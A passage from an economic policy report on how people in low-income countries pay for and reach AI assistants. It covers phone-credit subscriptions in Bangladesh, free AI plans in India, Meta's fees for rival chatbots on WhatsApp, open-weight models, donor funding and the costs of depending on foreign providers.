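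| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Reputation and influence for the developer | Yes, if it runs locally | The developer cannot take back copies |
| Government | Taxpayers | Better public services | Courts and voters can | It can cut the budget |
| Donor | The donor | Progress on its mission | Only partly | When the grant ends |

### Buying AI with phone credit

In September 2026 Bangladesh's two biggest operators started selling AI subscriptions within days of each other. Grameenphone's OneAI starts at 71 taka ($0.57) a month for students, and customers pay from their phone balance, according to Tanner's *Robi Axiata and Grameenphone join Bangladesh's AI subscription race*. The service offers eight models from six companies. The models include ChatGPT, Claude and two from China, DeepSeek and MiniMax, according to Telecompaper's *Grameenphone integrates major AI models into MyGP platform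 with OneAI launch*.

Its rival's service, Robi AI Space, offers a single subscription to several models or lets customers buy AI tokens with mobile data bundles. In November VEON, which owns a third Bangladeshi operator, launched RYZE AI. Customers of any operator can use it, with a free daily allowance and plans from 100 taka (about 80 cents), according to The Bangladesh Today's *RYZE AI opens 25-plus AI models to all mobile users* (2026).

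These services mainly solve a payment problem. Foreign AI companies usually want a credit card, and Dhaka Tribune reports that credit card penetration in Bangladesh is only 1.6%. Mobile operators already collect small sums from people without bank accounts, so they can make AI easier to pay for, as prepaid airtime did for calls.

The price limits what customers can get. At OpenAI's late-2026 prices, 57 cents would buy about 2,600 short answers from gpt-6-luna, its cheapest model, but only 26 from its most expensive one. It would buy fewer than four agent tasks, even with gpt-6-luna. Grameenphone also has to cover tax and its own costs from the same 57 cents. A plan this cheap can work only if customers mostly ask short questions or the operator restricts the better models.

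VEON designed RYZE for students, young professionals, content creators and aspiring entrepreneurs, not really for the poor. Customers need a smartphone that can run the operator's app, and 57 cents is more than a quarter of what many customers of remote rural towers spend on their phones each month.

Operators want new sources of income because calls and data have become cheap. GSMA's *Charting AI Monetisation* (2026) lists several ways they could make money from AI, including selling subscriptions through a marketplace and renting out processors to businesses. Grameenphone is trying both. It has built what it calls a "sovereign AI factory" in its own data centre with the American companies Nvidia and Cisco, according to The Business Standard's *GP taps AI for smarter services, greener operations*. That could keep a Bangladeshi company's data in Bangladesh, but Grameenphone's marketplace,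 OneAI, still depends on foreign companies, because the developers of ChatGPT and Claude decide what to charge and whom to serve.

Resale by operators is the commercial arrangement closest to how phones spread. The government can tax the sale, the regulator can act on complaints, and the customer can pay in small amounts. An operator with eight models can also replace one that becomes too expensive without asking customers to sign up again. The weakness of resale is that the operator needs a share of a very small payment. Robi's service runs on a platform from another company, Every.AI, which also needs a share.

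### India's year of free AI

AI companies went further in India and gave their paid plans away. In July 2025 the search company Perplexity offered a free year of its Pro plan to the operator Airtel's 360 million customers. In October Google said customers of Reliance Jio, India's largest operator, could get its AI Pro plan at no extra cost for 18 months. OpenAI had no partner operator. From 4 November it let anyone in India sign up for a free year of ChatGPT Go, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025).

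The AI companies were paying to gain users. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, said Perplexity was less well known than its rivals and needed to stay "in the game" to raise more money. Scroll.in reports that Perplexity's valuation rose after the Airtel deal. Airtel and Jio got a selling point that cost them little. Jio first offered the Google plan to customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, so it hardly reached people who could not afford a smartphone.

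The offers were popular but brought in very little money. India had 16% of the world's 3.8 billion downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but less than 1% of the in-app purchase revenue, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). The average Indian download therefore earned less than 6% as much as one elsewhere. ChatGPT's revenue in India fell 33% in November and 32% in December, according to The Hans India's *India Emerges as Global Leader in AI App Downloads*. The fall is weak evidence of how much Indians value ChatGPT, because OpenAI also gave the free year to people who were already paying for Go.

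The Perplexity offer was the first to shrink. Perplexity began asking people for a payment card, which Business Today (2026) describes as a way to separate casual users from those who might pay later. Some customers with outdated billing details lost access, according to Voice&Data's *Airtel wraps up Perplexity Pro deal, rolls out new benefit*. Rahul M's *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* (2026) reports that by early February 2026 Airtel had closed the offer to new customers and replaced it with a subscription to Adobe's design software. People who had already claimed the Perplexity offer kept their one-year subscription.

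Most people in poor countries don't have a payment card, so they can't take up an offer of AI access that requires one.

The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026. The plan then renews at 399 rupees (less than $5) a month unless the customer cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some people who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees a month. The offer could appear after they told OpenAI that the price was too high and that they might use Gemini instead. OpenAI is trying to charge these customers while Google's rival offer is still free, with the earliest 18-month subscriptions ending in spring 2027.

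It is too early to know how many people will pay, but OpenAI may not need many. Answering ten short questions a day for a year costs about 80 cents in computing at gpt-6-luna's list price. A free user who then subscribes for a year at 399 rupees a month brings in around $45 after sales tax, so OpenAI could cover everyone's free year if one user in 55 subscribed. If every answer needed long reasoning, the free year would cost about $10 a person, and more than one in four would have to subscribe. Free access to short answers could therefore last a long time, but free access to the most capable AI probably depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

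Advertisers may pay for some AI access. In August 2026 OpenAI announced adverts for users of its free and Go plans in India, according to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026). Facebook's results give an idea of what adverts could earn. In the last quarter of 2023 it made about $5.50 from each user in the Asia-Pacific region, compared with about $68 in the United States and Canada. The Asia-Pacific figure is roughly $1.80 a month, enough for about 8,000 short answers from the cheapest model but only 12 agent tasks.

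The average for the region includes Japan and Australia, and an Indian farm labourer is worth much less to advertisers. Still, a tenth of $1.80 would pay for more short answers than most people ask for. Adverts could keep a basic assistant free in poor countries indefinitely, as they have kept Facebook free, but they are unlikely to cover the cost of agents.

### Which assistants WhatsApp lets in

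Many people in poor countries already have a free AI assistant on their phones because Meta has put Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Meta pays for the computing out of its other income. Users don't need a new app, account or payment card, which makes this the easiest kind of AI to start using.

Other companies once offered their assistants through WhatsApp too. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp starting in January 2026, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft prepared to leave.

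Competition authorities objected first in Italy and then in Brazil, where CADE suspended the new terms on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm TLT. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that CADE saw a pattern in which Meta first welcomed other AI companies, then launched its own assistant with better access, and finally shut the others out. Meta replied that rival chatbots sent far more messages than ordinary customer service and had caused system failures at least three times.

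Meta then let rivals return in those countries but charged them for every reply. The price in Italy was about 6.9 cents from 16 February, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026). In Brazil it was 6.25 cents from 11 March, according to Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil* (2026).

Meta's WhatsApp fees would cost a rival chatbot's owner $18.75 a month for a user in Brazil who got ten replies a day. gpt-6-luna could write a month's replies for less than seven cents. A free service could not survive those fees. Other businesses in Brazil now pay WhatsApp about 0.68 cents a reply, according to Chatfuel, a company that builds chatbots, so Meta set its rivals' price about nine times as high.

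Meta is entitled to charge something, since it built WhatsApp and has to carry the traffic. Its argument about system failures would justify a limit on messages or a fee that covers the cost, but not charging nine times as much for a reply from a rival assistant as for a reply from a shop.

CADE reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It ruled that an expensive condition can have the same effect as a ban, and that Meta should keep paying a fine of 250,000 reais (about $50,000) a day until it let the chatbots operate without extra charges. Meta argued that CADE's original order had not prohibited a fee and that its price was reasonable. In mid-October, Meta's price page still listed a charge for AI companies in Brazil. Meta takes in $50,000 about every eight seconds, so it can easily afford to keep charging them and pay the fine.

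On 9 June the EU ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and keep it in place until the investigation ends (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The EU backed its order with a stronger threat, a fine for non-compliance of up to 10% of annual turnover, which for Meta would be around $20 billion. Meta said it would appeal (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). It had already stopped charging in Europe on 13 May, so the order mainly prevents it from bringing the fee back.

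In Africa and South Asia, where Meta can still exclude rivals, small countries have little leverage because losing the users in a country like Malawi would barely affect the company. Larger countries have more. In 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection authority fined Meta $220 million over its handling of users' data. Meta said in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but both are still available there. Several African countries acting together would have more leverage than any one alone, and they could copy most of their legal argument from Brazil.

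Narrower chatbots such as theTeacher.AI can stay on WhatsApp, but their operators have to pay to deliver replies as well as generate them. At the rate Chatfuel gives for India, delivering a thousand replies would cost $1.40 after the free monthly allowance, about six times as much as generating them with gpt-6-luna. Meta's new prices also make WhatsApp services more expensive for businesses that use ChatGPT, Claude or other companies' models, according to Outlook Business' *WhatsApp is launching a new pricing structure later this year* (2026). The cheapest way for a charity to stay on WhatsApp could therefore be to switch to Meta's AI, even if another model is better at the local language.

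### The lesson of Free Basics

India has already debated whether one company should decide what poor people get for free. In 2015 Facebook (now Meta) and Reliance Communications, a different operator from Jio, launched a service there that let customers open a limited set of websites, including Facebook, without paying for the data. This arrangement is known as zero-rating. Facebook soon named the service Free Basics and offered it in dozens of developing countries.

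Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, argued that some internet was better than none. He wrote that half the people who first went online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days. Opponents said that Facebook would become the gatekeeper for millions of people, and that a local company left out of Free Basics could not compete with one included in it. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content. Facebook closed Free Basics in India within days.

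The ban did not leave Indians offline. Scroll.in notes that India now has some of the world's cheapest mobile data. This is mostly because of Jio, which entered the market seven months after the ban with months of free data for any website and forced its competitors to cut their prices. A country that bans free services and has no company like Jio might end up with fewer people online. India's experience shows that a ban can be harmless where competition is fierce, though supporters of the ban often claim more than this.

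A ban like India's 2016 rule would do little about favouritism in AI. Jio gives its customers a Gemini subscription, but they still use data from their ordinary plans when they ask Gemini a question, so the offer does not break the rule. Free data is worth almost nothing for short text answers anyway, because they use so little of it. A company that wants to steer people to its own assistant can give away computing, which telecoms rules do not cover, or keep rivals out of its app, as Meta did.

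Zero-rating still matters for people who buy the cheap bundles that cover only WhatsApp. Such a bundle presumably includes Meta AI, which is part of the app, but not ChatGPT or Gemini. In countries where Meta is allowed to exclude rivals from WhatsApp, these customers have only one general-purpose assistant. This arrangement resembles Free Basics more than the Indian offers do, and it affects poorer people.

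A regulator could address this by requiring WhatsApp to admit other assistants on the same terms as other businesses, while letting operators keep selling the bundles. WhatsApp users would keep Meta AI and gain alternatives, whereas a ban would have taken free websites away from Free Basics users.

### Running a model that someone else has released

A country or company that distrusts all these providers can run an open-weight model on its own machines. The developer then cannot raise the price, read users' questions or withdraw the model. Several hosting companies may also offer the same model, so a service that uses it can switch between them.

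A small service is unlikely to save money by running its own model, though. If a charity rented a suitable data-centre chip for $2 an hour and ran it day and night, it would pay about $1,440 a month, enough to buy 6.5 million short answers from gpt-6-luna. At the average rate of use in Sierra Leone, around 780,000 teachers would have to use the service before the chip became cheaper, assuming one chip could serve them all. Better reasons for a small service to run its own model are to protect patients' records or to keep working when a foreign company changes its terms.

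Chinese companies have released many of the best open-weight models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. It attributed this partly to DeepSeek being free and partly to Chinese partnerships, including with Huawei. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates for Africa depend on many assumptions, but the explanation is plausible because DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a foreign payment card.

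Most of these people have probably never downloaded a model and instead use DeepSeek's app or website, which sends their questions to the company's servers in China. They depend on a Chinese company just as ChatGPT users depend on an American one. Only those who run a copy themselves, or pay a local company to do it, get the independence that open weights allow.

The supply of new Chinese models has become less certain. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around earlier limits on buying such chips. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access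 to those data centres. American officials have also accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, and want to stop the practice.

None of this affects an open-weight model that a school or clinic already has, which will explain fractions as well in 2030 as it does today. The risk is greater for services that need regular improvements, such as better Wolof or Twi, and for people who rely on DeepSeek's free chatbot, because running a chatbot also takes chips. A Chinese slowdown would reduce the choice of open-weight models, though some would still be available because Google and others release them too. It would also weaken the competition that has pushed American companies to cut their prices.

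### Governments and donors

The World Bank recommends that poor countries concentrate on "small AI", its term for affordable tools that do a particular job on ordinary devices, instead of large models and big data centres. The advice not to buy either is sensible, but there is little evidence for the small tools. The trials that found clear gains in African schools, including the World Bank's own, mostly used large foreign models.

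Some governments are trying to build more AI themselves. In 2024 India approved an AI programme worth about $1.25 billion, part of which subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups. India's Bhashini project provides translation and speech tools in 22 Indian languages. Nigeria released N-ATLaS, a model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, in 2025. Its developers adapted one of Meta's open-weight models, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch.

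Public money is most useful when spent on language data. A company has little reason to record thousands of hours of speech in a language whose speakers can hardly pay, but once the recordings exist, every developer can use them. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million to African Next Voices, which collected about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages. That is less than $250 an hour, including transcription. A government that cannot build a large data centre could afford several such collections.

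Buying answers from a foreign company is cheaper still. If a government gave 100,000 teachers the chatbot from Sierra Leone and they used it as much as the teachers there did, a year of answers from gpt-6-luna would cost about $2,200. Delivering them over WhatsApp at the Indian rate would add roughly $14,000. With OpenAI's most expensive model, the answers would cost about $217,000. Training the teachers for a single day would probably cost more than any of these, and the government would still need staff to check the answers and fix problems.

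In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 for each clinic, while a clinic with 50 patients a day would spend about $600 a year on computing if it paid four cents a patient, as Penda Health did in Nairobi. A health ministry could therefore probably keep paying for the AI after the donors left, but it would find it harder to replace broken tablets, pay for the connection and train new staff.

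Donors also pay for things that commercial services leave out. The GSMA's Innovation Fund for Impactful AI supports Metaschool AI, which aims to help rural students in Ghana, who have less access to tablets and fast internet than students in cities. Another grant recipient offers finance over WhatsApp, text message and voice call, and plans to use the money to improve its voice service and reach more people with feature phones. These customers are the most expensive to serve and the least able to pay, so the company might not have tried to reach more of them without a grant.

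Donor money can stop for reasons unrelated to the project. The US aid agency USAID, which helped pay for the forerunner of Tanzania's m-mama, closed in July 2025 after the American government changed its policy, and even a service that had met every target lost its funding. Governments are usually steadier funders, but m-mama's drivers waited so long for public money that many quit.

A ministry can lower the risk by paying part of the bill from the start. If it cannot budget for computing that costs four cents a patient, it is unlikely to cover the rest when the grant ends.

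### What depending on foreign companies costs

**Tax.** Mobile operators pay governments for licences and radio frequencies, and they pay tax on their sales and profits. A foreign AI company with no local office usually owes no ordinary profit tax, although many countries now charge sales tax on digital services from abroad. India's 18% tax makes up about 61 rupees of ChatGPT Go's 399-rupee monthly price. A million paying subscribers would generate roughly $8 million a year in tax, but the plan generated none during the year it was free.

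Adverts are harder to tax. In April 2025, during trade talks with the United States, India abolished its 6% tax on payments to foreign companies for online advertising. OpenAI announced adverts in India more than a year later. Kenya charges foreign digital companies a tax that works out at 3% of their Kenyan sales.

For now, lost tax is a weak reason to resist foreign AI. Few people in poor countries pay for AI, and those who use it buy more data from operators that do pay tax. The loss would be more serious if Kenyan firms stopped hiring local bookkeepers and designers and paid an American AI company instead. The government would then lose income tax as well, and the money would leave the country.

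**Data.** People tell an AI assistant things they would never tell a mobile operator, such as a symptom they are ashamed of or how much their shop owes. AI companies often use free customers' conversations to improve their models unless they opt out, and new users are unlikely to look for that setting. Buying AI access through a local operator does not necessarily protect people better. The operator knows who owns each SIM card and where the phone is, so if it could also see the questions, it would have a more intimate record than either company has alone. A government could get this record much more easily from a local operator than from a company in California.

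Keeping all data inside the country is therefore not always safer for the people whose data it is. It makes most sense for clinics and schools, which hold sensitive records about people who did not choose the software. A rule forbidding providers from training on patients' or pupils' conversations would address much of the danger and cost far less than a national data centre.

**Prices and withdrawal.** A foreign company can double its price or stop serving a country, and a small country can do little about it. How much harm this does depends on how easily people can switch. A developer can often replace one model with another quickly by changing the connection, retesting the answers and adjusting the instructions. Grameenphone already offers eight models side by side.

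Replacing WhatsApp would be much harder, because people use it to talk to everyone they know. If Meta barred teachers' chatbots from WhatsApp, theTeacher.AI would have to persuade each teacher to install an app or pay for text messages. The company that controls access to users may have more power than the one that owns the model, although the debate about dependence focuses on model ownership. Safaricom had this kind of power in mobile money.

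Countries would also lose something by doing without foreign AI. For a teacher in Sierra Leone, the realistic alternative to AI was a slow web page that was more often wrong, or no help at all. Dependence is still light, and very few clinics or schools in poor countries would have to close today if their AI stopped working. A government that refused all foreign AI services would therefore give up real benefits to avoid a danger that is mostly in the future.

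That also makes this a good time to negotiate. A ministry that is choosing a supplier can insist on keeping its own lesson plans, test questions and conversation records, getting several months' notice before a price rise, and having the right to switch models. It will have much less bargaining power once every teacher in the country has learned to use one company's product.
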